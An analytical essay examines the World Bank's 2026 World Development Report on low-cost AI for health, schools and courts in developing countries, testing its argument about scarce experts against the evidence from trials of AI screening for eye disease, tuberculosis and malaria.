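# The World Bank's 2026 case for low-cost AI in the health care, schools and courts of developing countries

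## What the World Bank recommended in August 2026

The World Bank, an international organization that lends to and advises the governments of poorer countries, publishes a book-length World Development Report on a single subject each year. *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 4 August 2026, examines what AI can do for developing countries, meaning those the Bank classes as low- or middle-income. Gaurav Nayyar directed the team that wrote it. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, gave the team overall guidance and wrote the foreword.

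The World Bank advised governments to adopt inexpensive AI tools that already exist, adapt them to local languages, laws and ways of working, and leave the most advanced models to the few countries that can afford to build them. The case rests largely on a shortage of experts, because software might do part of the work where doctors, teachers and trained officials are few. Gill and Nayyar also want governments to move quickly. The Bank says AI can do "in a decade what might otherwise take a century".

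Much of the book, though, is about what AI tools need in order to work, which the World Bank calls "complements": electricity, an internet connection, devices, data, skills and working institutions. Many places lack them. In 2024, 32 percent of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68 percent had no consistent internet access. The Bank's recommendations to governments therefore begin with power, broadband and basic literacy. It also advises governments, as buyers of AI tools, to digitize paper records, hire people who can judge a vendor's claims, test tools before and after purchase, and write contracts that let an agency switch suppliers. On regulation, the Bank favors starting with voluntary industry standards, turning to existing laws where those fall short, and adding new rules for the gaps that remain.

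### Adopt, adapt, advance

Adopting AI means using a tool as its maker supplies it, such as a general chatbot for drafting letters or commercial software that reads X-rays. Adapting it means changing the tool to suit the place where people will use it. A developer might train an existing model further on local data, link it to a ministry's rules and manuals, or add a voice line for people who cannot read. Advancing means building frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and the data centers that run them. Hardly any developing country can afford that. The World Bank projected that capital spending by five American companies would reach $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's economy produced in 2025.

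Gill calls adaptation "the mainstay" of the strategy because AI trained on data from one country often works poorly in another. In Nigeria, one medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Even a rich country may do better to adapt AI than to advance it. Singapore's national AI program set out to train its own language models from scratch for the languages of Southeast Asia. When better open models appeared, which anyone may download and modify, it switched to customizing those.

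How far a government should go depends on the agency in question. The World Bank grades agencies by their readiness and gives each grade a different starting point:

| State of the agency | Adopt | Adapt | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records partly on paper, weak oversight | Start here | Targeted pilots | Not recommended |
| Working administrative systems, some oversight | Feasible | Start here | Rarely, with a strong case |
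| Shared, well-governed data and broad digital skills | Feasible | Default for many high-value uses | Selective strategic investment only |

This is somewhat at odds with making adaptation the main approach. The places that differ most from where a tool was developed are often poor, and their agencies tend to fall in the top row, where the Bank advises little more than pilots of adapted AI. Somebody else, such as a company, charity or university, will have to do most of the adapting there. The Bank more or less accepts this. It expects governments mainly to buy AI, since they usually have the data but not the people to build applications.

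### What "small AI" means

The tools the Bank has in mind are called small AI, and they are small in quite different ways.

An AI model stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters. As a rough guide, the World Bank says a model with up to 10 billion parameters can run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection, while one with more than 100 billion needs a data center and constant internet access. Models of a given ability have been shrinking fast. The smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024.

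A tool can also be small in scope, with one job such as spotting disease on a leaf. Sometimes the model itself is large and runs in a distant data center, but a farmer can reach it by voice call or text from a basic phone.

The World Bank describes five small AI applications in some detail, and for a buyer they are very different products. Nuru, which diagnoses crop disease from a photo, and Cough Against TB, which screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough, both run offline on a phone. PROMPTS, a Kenyan service that answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers by text, uses a small model on its own server. But Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, and Ask Viamo Anything, a voice service for people without internet access, depend on a large model in the cloud. Several of the advantages the Bank lists for small AI come from using small or open models. Small models use far less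 power, and an organization that runs an open model on its own hardware pays no fee per use and can keep its data in the country. A service like Rori has the reach of small AI but not these benefits. It may still be cheap, but only while its supplier keeps prices low.

The web page for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) omits most of this and describes small AI as "low-cost tools" that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones.

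Smaller models, however, do worse on complex or open-ended tasks, and they fail more often when conditions differ from those in their training data. The Bank therefore recommends matching the model to the risk, since a tool that is good enough for an everyday task may be far from adequate for disease screening. The market will not always supply these tools either. A service for people too poor to pay may never recover the cost of building it, even if it costs little to run, so the Bank sees a role for public money and public data.

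### Front end and back end

AI systems also differ in what they produce. Predictive AI uses data to forecast an outcome or assign a score or label. For example, it can forecast whether a river will flood or assess whether an X-ray shows signs of tuberculosis. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or code in response to a request. Most current chatbots use language models, which are generative models trained on very large amounts of text.

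In Chapter 5, on public services, Nayyar's team sorts government AI in another way, by who operates it. Front-end AI is used where government meets citizens, such as in clinics and classrooms, and has thousands or millions of users. Back-end AI is run by a small team of experts inside the administration. The chapter opens with an example of each: a Brazilian schoolteacher who plans lessons with ChatGPT, and software that helps Kenya's courts assign mediators to cases. Because the distinction depends on who operates the AI, a writing assistant for thousands of civil servants counts as front-end even if no member of the public ever sees it, and a weather forecast that one central office produces counts as back-end even though farmers act on it.

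Front-end and back-end AI differ in cost and difficulty. Each additional user of a front-end tool may need a device, a connection, a software license and some training, so the cost grows with the number of users. Most of the money for a back-end system goes into setting it up, and running it afterwards is comparatively cheap. The World Bank concludes that back-end AI "may therefore be more feasible" for governments in the near term, provided that their records are good enough to train and check it.

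AI applications that are easier to deploy are not necessarily safer. Between 2015 and 2019, the Dutch tax administration used an automated system to look for welfare fraud, and it wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people, a disproportionate number of them from migrant backgrounds. Some lost their jobs or went bankrupt, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021. By contrast, a teacher can catch a bad AI-generated lesson plan before using it in class.

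### The terms of the evidence

Choosing among these uses takes evidence, and a few technical terms come up constantly in it.

In a randomized trial, researchers use chance to decide which people, clinics or schools receive a tool and which go without. Clinics that volunteer for new software are probably better run to begin with, so their patients might have done better anyway. Random assignment, with enough participants, should make the two groups alike in everything except the tool, so researchers can credit a difference in outcome to it. The choice of outcome still matters, because software can get nurses to follow the guidelines more closely without making any patient healthier.

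Trials in schools use different tests with different scales, so researchers report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. The World Bank puts the average gain from AI tutoring at 0.12 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves a student from the exact middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The Bank also translates such gains into time at school, counting one standard deviation as at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in developing countries:

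0.12 × 4.7 ≈ 0.56 years

Half a year of schooling sounds like a much larger gain than five percentiles, but here they describe the same improvement. The conversion implies that an ordinary school year raises scores by only about 0.2 standard deviations, so even a modest gain on the test equals many months of schooling.

The two basic measures of a screening tool are sensitivity, the share of sick people it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose 10,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have tuberculosis. A tool with 90 percent sensitivity flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10. If its specificity is also 90 percent, it clears 8,910 of the 9,900 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 990. Only 90 of the 1,080 people flagged, or one in twelve, are ill. Higher sensitivity means more sick people get treatment, and higher specificity saves money on follow-up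 tests.

The World Bank reports in its overview that Cough Against TB "correctly flagged 9 in 10 people", which could be mistaken for overall accuracy. Later in the book, it specifies that the app flagged 9 in 10 of the people who actually had tuberculosis. This figure measures only sensitivity, so it does not show how many healthy people the app would send for an unnecessary test.

### The public message and Chapter 5

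In the World Bank's press release (2026), Gill summarized the recommendations in one sentence, saying that developing countries can bring better medical care, education, judicial services and farm advice within reach of millions by adapting "small, low-cost AI tools to local conditions". News reports shortened this further. Kulkarni (2026), in *World Bank*, an article for the Indian news site Rediff, opened with low-cost tools that would bring better medical care, education and judicial services to millions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026), which cited the news agency AFP, referred to tools "to deliver better governance outcomes".

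That last phrase is the press's wording. The World Bank does expect AI to help governments collect taxes and run social programs, but good governance is at least as much a condition for AI's benefits as a result of them. In the same press release, the Bank lists institutional quality, along with power, connectivity and skills, among the gaps that governments must close before AI can deliver its promised benefits.

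Chapter 5 is much more selective than the press release. Among front-end uses, Nayyar's team sees "strong support for adoption at scale" in medical imaging, tutoring and personalized information for citizens, such as advice for college applicants. Language models that advise frontline health workers on diagnosis and treatment are "not yet a priority", because the evidence up to early 2026 was mixed. The World Bank's praise for PROMPTS is consistent with this, because a chatbot that answers a mother's questions is closer to personalized information.

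The case for even the favored uses looks less settled on a closer reading. In the chapter's box on tutoring, the team warns that the studies so far are a small set of pilots, that published findings may overstate the average effect, and that developing countries need more rigorous trials. Those warnings are hard to reconcile with strong support for adoption at scale.

The gap is widest for the courts. None of the five small AI applications that the World Bank describes serves a court. The court system that Chapter 5 covers at most length, Kenya's, is back-end software for court staff, and people with disputes don't access it from basic phones. Gill is more open about this in his foreword than in his press statement. He writes in the foreword that, to extend medical, judicial and educational services, the report points to predictive AI in the back end "instead of generative AI at the frontline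 of service delivery". This doesn't quite match Chapter 5, where the team's recommendations include tutoring, a front-end use that is often generative.

The foreword and the overview of the World Bank's report also differ in tone about results so far. In the foreword, Gill writes that the effects on public services "have been impressive" and mentions clinics in Bangladesh that screened 40 percent more patients a day for diabetic eye disease. In the overview, Nayyar's team writes that definitive evidence of AI "improving service delivery at scale" is hard to find. Both statements can be true, since a tool may do well in a handful of clinics long before it changes a national health service. But a minister buying for a whole country needs evidence that a tool works at that scale, and by the Bank's own account there is very little.

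## The argument that AI can make up for scarce experts

The World Bank begins Chapter 1 with two examples of the same technology. In Kenya in 2023, researchers gave maize farmers a chatbot that answered questions about planting, pests and soil, a job previously done by government advisers on occasional farm visits. The farmers gained advice that had been hard to get. At about the same time, AI at an outsourcing firm in India was taking over customer service tasks such as looking up accounts and giving scripted answers. The firm already had staff who could do this work, and they mostly stood to lose.

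The Bank's case for AI in developing countries rests on that contrast. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developing countries have too few people who can do skilled thinking tasks, such as diagnosing an illness.
2. AI can do some of these tasks, or help people with less training to do them.
3. A technology brings the largest gains where the thing it supplies is scarcest.
4. Therefore, AI can bring its largest gains where experts are fewest.

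Earlier software could do little of experts' work, because a programmer had to write out every rule. An experienced crop adviser can often identify a disease from a blurry photo of a leaf without being able to explain how. AI learns patterns from examples, so nobody has to turn the adviser's judgment into rules.

### How few experts there are

Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians per 10,000 people in 2019, against 16.7 worldwide. Primary schools in low-income countries have about 40 pupils per teacher, compared with about 15 in high-income countries. To match that, they would need more than two and a half times as many teachers. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are scarcer still. The World Bank treats 100 per million people as the minimum for adequate coverage, and only the high-income countries as a group reach it:

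| Country group | Radiologists | Per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 910 | 1 |
| Lower-middle-income | 48,394 | 14 |
| Upper-middle-income | 181,677 | 72 |
| High-income | 128,566 | 104 |

Training more experts to fill the shortage is slow and expensive. Training a physician takes almost a decade, and the Bank estimates that a country that starts expanding its professional workforce today will wait a generation for the full results.

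These figures count people, but AI does only particular tasks. A program that reads X-rays does part of a radiologist's job and none of a midwife's. Qualified people may also be available even where the count is low. In an endnote to Chapter 1, the World Bank says that its earlier reports on health, public services and agriculture documented shortages of professionals even though the supply of labor was often not the binding constraint. A clinic may have no doctor because the ministry cannot pay one. AI might still help there by being cheaper than a doctor, but that is a different argument, which depends on what the tools cost.

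### Three ways to stretch expertise

AI could lower the expertise an occupation requires. The World Bank gives the example of a branch manager in finance or insurance. If software handles the risk and compliance work, a junior officer may be able to do the rest of the job.

AI could also allow task shifting, which means moving work from scarce specialists to less trained staff. With an AI tool, a junior farm adviser could identify pests and interpret soil readings, freeing the agronomist who used to do this for other work. A nurse with image-reading software could screen patients for a disease that previously only a specialist could spot.

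AI could also make existing staff more productive without changing their jobs much. A teacher who uses it to grade homework faster has more time to teach.

The theory about entry requirements comes from Autor and Thompson (2025), two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Expertise*, they argue that the effect of automation depends on which tasks a machine takes over as well as how many. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give the example of an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. If those were the hardest tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls. If they were the easiest, the remaining work takes more expertise, so pay rises but fewer people qualify.

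Autor and Thompson found both patterns among American occupations. In bookkeeping, for example, computers took over the simpler work. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell by a third while their real hourly pay rose by nearly 40 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*.

This is awkward for the World Bank, because much of the help it proposes for teachers and principals is relief from paperwork, which is mostly the easy part of the job. Removing it gives current staff more time but does not widen the pool of people who could become teachers. If Autor and Thompson are right, it may even narrow that pool.

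The Bank estimates where generative AI might lower entry requirements among occupations that are relatively scarce in developing countries. Its list includes pharmacists, dieticians, software developers, university teachers and hotel receptionists, but not doctors, nurses, schoolteachers or judges. So the case for AI in clinics, schools and courts has to rest mainly on task shifting and on help for existing staff.

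For task shifting, the World Bank cites David Autor's essay *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024). Autor, who sat on the academic committee that advised the Bank's team, was writing about the United States and presented the essay as an argument about what is possible, not a forecast. The Bank likewise cautions in Chapter 1 that causal evidence on each of these routes is "still evolving", and that it describes them to illustrate AI's potential.

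AI also cannot save existing staff more time than their tasks take. Principals in Africa, Asia and Latin America report spending 30 to 35 percent of their time on administration and budgeting. If AI did all of this work, they would have roughly 50 percent more time for everything else. That would be a large gain for principals, but a similar gain among doctors would close only a small part of the gap in Sub-Saharan Africa, which would need nearly six times as many doctors to reach the world average.

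### Whether the gains are largest where experts are fewest

The World Bank's argument assumes that a technology is worth most where what it supplies is scarcest. This premise comes from economic research on "weak links", the parts of a process that hold back the rest. The Bank compares AI to electricity, arguing that a country short of power gains most from technology that supplies more of it.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it applies to the weakest link, and that may not be expertise. Imagine a clinic that can diagnose 20 patients a day and has enough medicine for 30. The number it can treat is the smaller of the two:

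min(20, 30) = 20

If a clinic can diagnose 20 patients and has medicine for 30, using AI to double the number of diagnoses to 40 would let it treat 30 patients instead of 20. If it had medicine for only 20, AI would not increase the number of patients treated. A poor district may well be short of doctors, medicine and electricity at once.

The most serious problem with the argument is that AI depends on things, such as literacy and internet access, that tend to be scarce in the same places as experts. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 89 percent of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text, so a tutor that works by text message is of little use to most of them. By April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had taken up ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent of those in low-income countries, where far fewer people are online. As of mid-2026, Rwanda was the only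 one of the 25 low-income countries with a published national AI strategy.

The World Bank's growth estimates also show larger gains from AI in rich countries. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing countries. On current trends, the Bank expects the productivity benefits to be more than twice as large in advanced economies, and it attributes about two-thirds of that gap to their wider use of AI.

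These figures don't refute the scarcity argument, because growth rates leave out much of what an early diagnosis is worth to a patient. Each use of AI could also be worth more in a poor country, even if rich countries benefit more in total because they use it more. But "worth most where experts are fewest" then describes what AI could do under better conditions, and governments have to plan for current ones.

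In reply, the Bank proposes both small AI and public investment in power, internet access and schooling. Small AI is a good answer for some single tasks, such as checking a crop for disease. But the Bank acknowledges that infrastructure takes time to build and that education and skills accumulate gradually, and that kind of delay was the reason for turning to AI.

### Knowing which advice to take

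Even people with a phone and a good connection have to decide what to do with the advice they get. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) report a randomized trial in Kenya. They gave some small business owners access to an AI adviser built on GPT-4, then compared their revenues and profits with those of owners without access.

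On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10 percent worse because of it, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The difference seemed to come from which advice the owners chose to follow, rather than from the questions they asked or the answers they received.

The World Bank cites this experiment in its overview but leaves out the losses. It says the app benefited only businesses that were already performing well and were better at choosing and applying the advice. A reader would probably conclude that the other owners gained nothing, but they ended up worse off. The struggling owners presumably had the least business expertise, so if AI can make up for scarce experts, they should have gained the most.

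The Bank also cites some contrary evidence from studies of customer support, professional writing and software development, in which AI helped less experienced workers catch up. Perhaps mistakes are easier to notice in that kind of work. A customer service agent deals with one query at a time and soon hears if the answer was wrong, whereas a shopkeeper who follows poor advice on what to stock may not find out for months.

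The Bank's remedy is to teach people how to assess what AI produces, and enough about the subject to do so. That is sensible, but knowledge of the subject is scarce. Better models should also help. GPT-4 is now an old model, and if newer systems give less bad advice, it matters less whether users can spot it.

For now, the scarcity argument is stronger for tools that leave the user little to judge, such as a program that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Open-ended advice is riskier for people with little training, and health workers in Nigeria had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones.

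### Moving the queue

In Chapter 5, the World Bank warns that wider access at one level of a public service could create bottlenecks further along, especially in health care. Even if an AI tool works well, patients may still have to wait at a later stage.

Suppose the nurses in a district refer 10 patients a week to the only eye surgeon, who can operate on 10. With AI screening, the nurses find 14 patients a week who need surgery. The surgeon can still operate on only 10, so the waiting list grows by four a week, or about 200 a year. The screening may still save some people's sight, because the surgeon can now take the most urgent cases first.

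AI could also reduce the supply of experts in the long run. The Bank notes that AI tools may worsen shortages of radiologists or teachers if they make the work less satisfying or damage job prospects. A government with fewer radiologists would have fewer people able to check the software. If AI takes over entry-level work, beginners lose some of the jobs in which they would have learned.

The World Bank only partly answers this problem. In Chapter 1, it describes a feedback loop in which better-equipped workers get more out of their machines and buildings, so an agency that was short of skilled staff can expand faster. This is plausible where an X-ray machine stands idle because nobody can read the images, but the loop doesn't help where the next step requires another specialist. In Chapter 5, the Bank says that very little is known about how AI tools affect whole systems, and it advises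 governments to look at a tool's outcomes, including unintended ones, as well as the model's accuracy. Before buying anything for a screening program, a ministry could estimate how many patients the program will find and how many the hospitals can treat.

### A decade or a century

Gill makes the argument most boldly in the foreword to the World Bank's report, writing that AI could extend costly services to billions of people in a decade instead of the century it might otherwise take. Two headings in the overview repeat the idea, though one of them, "Doing in a decade what once took a century", compares AI with the past instead of with a future without AI.

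The foreword, the overview and Chapter 1, which sets out the scarcity argument in full, contain no calculation to support the claim. Chapter 1 comes closest when it remarks on how long it takes to train a physician or build up a workforce. It also reports how much later poorer countries adopted earlier technologies than richer ones: about 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. This shrinking lag is a reason to think that AI will arrive quickly, but it doesn't measure how quickly AI could make up for missing doctors.

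A century is not an absurd figure. To reach the 2019 world average, Sub-Saharan Africa would need about 5.8 times as many doctors per head:

16.7 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 5.8

If the number of doctors per head grew by 1.8 percent a year, that would take about 100 years. Doing it in ten would require growth of 19 percent a year, and AI would need to supply the difference by doing work that doctors now do. But the World Bank doesn't give a growth rate for doctors alongside the claim or estimate how much of their work AI could take on, so its argument gives no reason to expect ten years rather than thirty or fifty.

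## Trials of AI that reads medical images and test results

Image-reading software requires little judgment from its user, so medical imaging should be the easiest place to show that AI can make up for missing specialists. The World Bank cites randomized trials on diabetic eye disease, tuberculosis and malaria, though the malaria trial tested cash incentives. In the other two trials, clinics with AI dealt with patients faster, but there is little evidence that AI improved anyone's health.

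### How AI divides the work

Without AI, a specialist examines every patient, including the many who turn out to be healthy. With AI, a less trained worker takes a picture, software decides who may be ill, and the specialist sees only those people. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, describe the steps at an eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh:

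1. An operator photographed the patient's retina, the layer at the back of the eye that senses light. Operators had learned to do this from an online course and remote coaching.
2. The software checked the quality of the photographs and told the operator to retake any that were too poor.
3. Within a minute, it gave one of three answers: disease present, disease absent, or photographs unreadable.
4. Patients without disease went home, and a specialist examined the rest.

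Step 3 depends on a threshold, the point at which the software flags a result as suspicious. The eye software's threshold is fixed at the stage of disease where a patient needs a specialist. CAD4TB, a Dutch program that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, gives a score of up to 100 and lets the user set the threshold. Researchers in Malawi chose 45 for an outpatient clinic and 60 for a hospital. A lower threshold catches more sick people but sends more healthy people for further tests, so the right choice depends partly on how many tests a clinic can afford.

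The software only reads the image. Someone still has to take it, and a chest X-ray requires a machine, electricity and usually a radiographer.

A trial can measure success at any point along this path. Process outcomes include the number of patients seen, referrals kept and treatments started. Health outcomes include sight, survival and quality of life, and they don't always improve when process outcomes do. For example, a patient who gets a prompt referral may never go, and one who starts treatment today might have started next week anyway.

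### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, often before the patient notices anything. Specialists can treat this condition, called diabetic retinopathy, with lasers or injections, so finding it early can save a person's sight.

In the Bangladesh trial, Abramoff and colleagues randomized clinic days instead of patients. They gave the AI exam to 993 people with diabetes over four months in 2022. On 51 days, patients the software cleared went home. On the other 54 days, every patient went on to see a specialist, whatever the software found. Neither the specialists nor the staff who decided how many patients to admit knew which kind of day it was.

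The World Bank reports that AI increased the number of patients screened per day by 39.5 percent. But the trial didn't measure that. The figure refers to completed visits per hour of a specialist's time, and only among patients with diabetes. "Screened" is misleading too, because the software examined patients on both kinds of day. The trial's published counts make it possible to work out the daily figures as well:

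| Completed visits | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes patients, per specialist-hour | 1.14 | 1.59 | +39.5% |
| All patients, per specialist-hour | 3.36 | 4.05 | +21% |
| Diabetes patients, per clinic day | 17.0 | 23.3 | +37% |
| All patients, per clinic day | 50.1 | 59.1 | +18% |

Visits per specialist-hour are a sensible measure if the hospital is short of specialists. But a health minister who reads "40 percent more patients a day" would probably expect that increase across the whole clinic, where the actual increase was less than half as large.

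The specialists saw about 1.12 diabetes patients an hour on both kinds of day. The entire gain came from 331 people whom the software cleared without a specialist. The hospital gave their places to others because it had far more patients than it could see. A clinic with a short queue would have had fewer people to fill those places.

The AI software is also meant only for people with no symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of the disease it detects. Fewer than half of the 2,109 diabetes patients who came to the clinic qualified and took part.

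The extra visits did not lead to more treatment. Specialists scheduled 0.61 treatments for diabetic eye disease per day with AI and 0.70 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Abramoff and colleagues point out that the specialists could concentrate on more serious cases. The patients they saw after the AI exam had an average severity score of 2.80, compared with 1.06 on days without AI. But some increase was inevitable because the AI exam had screened out most of the healthy patients, and severity across all patients was about the same on days with and without AI.

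Judged against human graders, the software had a specificity of 84.0 percent and a sensitivity of 93.9 percent, so it would miss about six of every 100 people with the disease. As a precaution, the researchers advised patients it had cleared to have another eye exam in three months instead of the usual twelve. A hospital that did this routinely would lose some of the time saved by using the software.

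This is good evidence that AI can free up specialists in a crowded hospital. But it comes from one hospital with three specialists, and at least one author is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, the company that makes the software. The patients had also already reached an eye clinic, while the World Bank most wants to reach people who have not.

In Rwanda, Mathenge and colleagues (2022) studied whether patients go to a specialist when told to. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of research on diabetic retinopathy, the team screened 827 people with diabetes, and the AI flagged 275 for referral. About half of them, chosen at random, were told immediately. The others were told later, after a person had graded the photographs. Of those told immediately, 51.5 percent went to the referral appointment, compared with 39.6 percent of those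 told later. Those told immediately also went sooner.

The World Bank gives this as a 30.1 percent increase, which is correct as a relative figure:

51.5 ÷ 39.6 ≈ 1.30

The absolute difference is 12 percentage points, or about 16 people if the groups were of equal size. If timing made no difference, a gap at least this big would occur in about one trial in twenty (p = 0.048), so the finding is encouraging but not secure. Nearly half of those who heard immediately still did not go.

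The Bank credits AI grading for the gain in the Rwanda trial. But *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, another review, explains that AI had selected the patients in both groups. The main difference between the groups was how soon patients got their results. A human grader who answered within minutes might have done just as well, but few clinics in Rwanda are likely to have one available, which is the practical argument for the software. The second review found six studies on whether AI gets more patients to follow up. Only two were randomized trials, the one in Rwanda and one among young people in the United States.

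A larger trial in Tanzania has a better measure of success. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a plan to give 2,364 people either an AI result and counseling on the spot or a phone call after a person graded their photographs, typically two to four weeks later. The researchers would then count how many of those who truly needed a specialist went to the eye clinic, whereas in the Rwandan figures, a healthy person who kept an unnecessary appointment could count as a success. The Tanzanian trial's main outcome is still attendance rather than sight.

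### Tuberculosis

Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year even though drugs can cure it, so earlier diagnosis should save lives. The World Health Organization recommended computer-aided X-ray reading for tuberculosis screening in 2021. MacPherson, Webb and colleagues (2021) noted in *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* that its effect on patients was still unknown at the time.

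Their own trial randomly assigned 1,462 adults with a cough at a health center in Blantyre, Malawi, to three groups. The first received the clinic's usual care. The second was also offered an HIV test and help starting treatment, because HIV makes tuberculosis much more likely. The third was offered all of that plus a chest X-ray, which CAD4TB scored. Anyone whose X-ray scored 45 or more was asked for a sputum sample for a rapid laboratory test, and those who tested positive started tuberculosis treatment.

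| After 56 days | Usual care | HIV test | HIV test and AI-read X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started tuberculosis treatment | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Median days until they started | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Found to have undiagnosed or untreated tuberculosis | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Known to have died | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The World Bank says the trial demonstrated the benefits of computer-aided screening for starting treatment. The trial did show a benefit from the HIV test and X-ray together. People in the third group, who had both, started treatment at 2.86 times the rate of those in the first, with a plausible range of 1.04 to 7.87. The effect of adding the X-ray can be seen by comparing the third group with the second, which also had the HIV test. That ratio was 1.89, but its range of 0.80 to 4.46 includes no effect.

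The trial also didn't compare AI with a human reader. The third group got an X-ray, software to read it and a prompt sputum test, none of which the other groups routinely got. A radiologist on site might have achieved the same result, but clinics like this one don't normally have one.

The trial found no health benefit attributable to the AI. Deaths and undiagnosed tuberculosis were about equally common with and without it. Quality of life was slightly better in the third group than under usual care, but it improved just as much in the group that got only the HIV test.

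One problem was that the researchers found very little tuberculosis. They had expected 17 percent of participants to start treatment, but fewer than 2 percent did. They suspect that HIV treatment and other public health work had already reduced the disease in Blantyre. With so few cases, the trial could have missed a real benefit.

Because the threshold was low, the software flagged 305 of the 448 people who had an X-ray. Of those, 279 completed the laboratory test and 12 had tuberculosis, so the clinic ran about 23 tests for each case it found. The software was supposed to reduce laboratory work, but MacPherson and colleagues estimate that, at this setting, the clinic tested about the same share of patients as it would have by following Malawi's symptom-based guidelines.

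A second trial in Malawi used CAD4TB with patients at much higher risk. Burke, Nyirenda and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Tuberculosis Diagnosis With Computer-aided Chest X-ray and Urine Lipoarabinomannan in Adults*, studied 415 adults with HIV admitted to Zomba Central Hospital. Depending on the day they arrived, patients got either usual care or usual care plus an AI-read X-ray and two urine tests for tuberculosis. The additional tests nearly doubled the share who started tuberculosis treatment, from 11.5 to 22.2 percent. But 26.1 percent of the patients who were assigned the additional tests died within 56 days, compared with 25.0 percent of those under usual care.

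AI probably had little to do with the increase in treatment. Burke and colleagues attribute most of it to one of the urine tests, which the hospital already had. Malawi's guidelines recommended that test for every inpatient with HIV, but only 38.5 percent of the usual-care group got it. The hospital might have gained most of the extra diagnoses without AI by following the guidelines.

The trial was too small for the two percentages to settle whether the risk of death changed. The data are compatible with anything from a 28 percent lower risk to a 53 percent higher one. Two earlier trials of the same urine test found fewer deaths among high-risk patients, so better diagnosis can save lives in such hospitals.

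### Malaria tests in Kenyan pharmacies

Many Kenyans with a fever buy malaria drugs at a pharmacy without taking a test. A funder could discourage this by subsidizing the drugs only for people who test positive, but it would need proof of the result. AI can help provide it. PharmAccess, a nonprofit that works on health care in Africa, describes an app called HealthPulse, in which a health worker photographs the used test and the software reads it as positive, negative or invalid. The AI's role here is closer to auditing than to replacing a scarce expert.

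The World Bank describes an app of this kind in Kenyan drug shops and says the program significantly increased testing. The trial behind that statement was about payments. In *Designing Incentive Contracts to Improve the Diagnosis and Treatment of Malaria* (2024), Dieci, Gertler and Kolstad randomly divided 140 pharmacies into four equal groups. One group carried on as before. In the second, customers got a discount on the malaria test and, if it was positive, on the recommended drug. In the third, the pharmacy received the money instead, and in the fourth, customers and the pharmacy shared it. The total was 200 Kenyan shillings, about two dollars, in each of the three payment groups.

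At the pharmacies without incentives, 8 percent of customers with suspected malaria took a test and 87 percent bought the recommended drug. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of those buyers did not have malaria. The incentives raised testing by an average of 25 percentage points and cut purchases of the drug by 14 points, largely because people who tested negative did not buy it. Whether the customer or the pharmacy was paid made no clear difference.

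These effects are large, and they matter because unnecessary use promotes drug resistance and can delay the right treatment. But the trial randomly assigned who was paid, not who had AI. All 140 pharmacies used the same sales software, and independent staff verified the claims before any money went out. The trial therefore can't show what image-reading AI adds. Like the eye trials, it also measured what people did, not whether they recovered.

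AI might still make such a program cheaper to run. Google's *HealthPulse AI Leverages MediaPipe to Increase Health Equity* describes incentive programs in which people had to review every image and transaction, and suggests that AI could let them review only the suspicious ones. That would save a lot of work in a large program. Maisha Meds, the Kenyan company behind this program, aims to add 2,500 pharmacies and clinics in three countries, according to MESA's *Scaling a Digital Approach to Targeted Malaria Treatment*.

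### Trials large enough to measure health

Serious outcomes are rare among people who come to a clinic with a cough, so only a very large trial can detect a change in how often they occur. In Blantyre, 0.7 percent of the usual-care group died. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-quarter fall in that rate, a trial would need roughly 31,000 people in each group, more than 60 times as many as MacPherson and colleagues had. Trials of very sick patients can be much smaller. At a hospital where a quarter of such patients die, about 1,100 per group would be enough to detect a fall to 20 percent.

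In February 2026, the Wellcome Trust, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and a third foundation committed $60 million over three years to evaluations of health AI in developing countries, including tools that read scans, The Borgen Project reported. That sum would not pay for many trials with 31,000 people in each group, so trials that measure survival will probably have to focus on high-risk patients.

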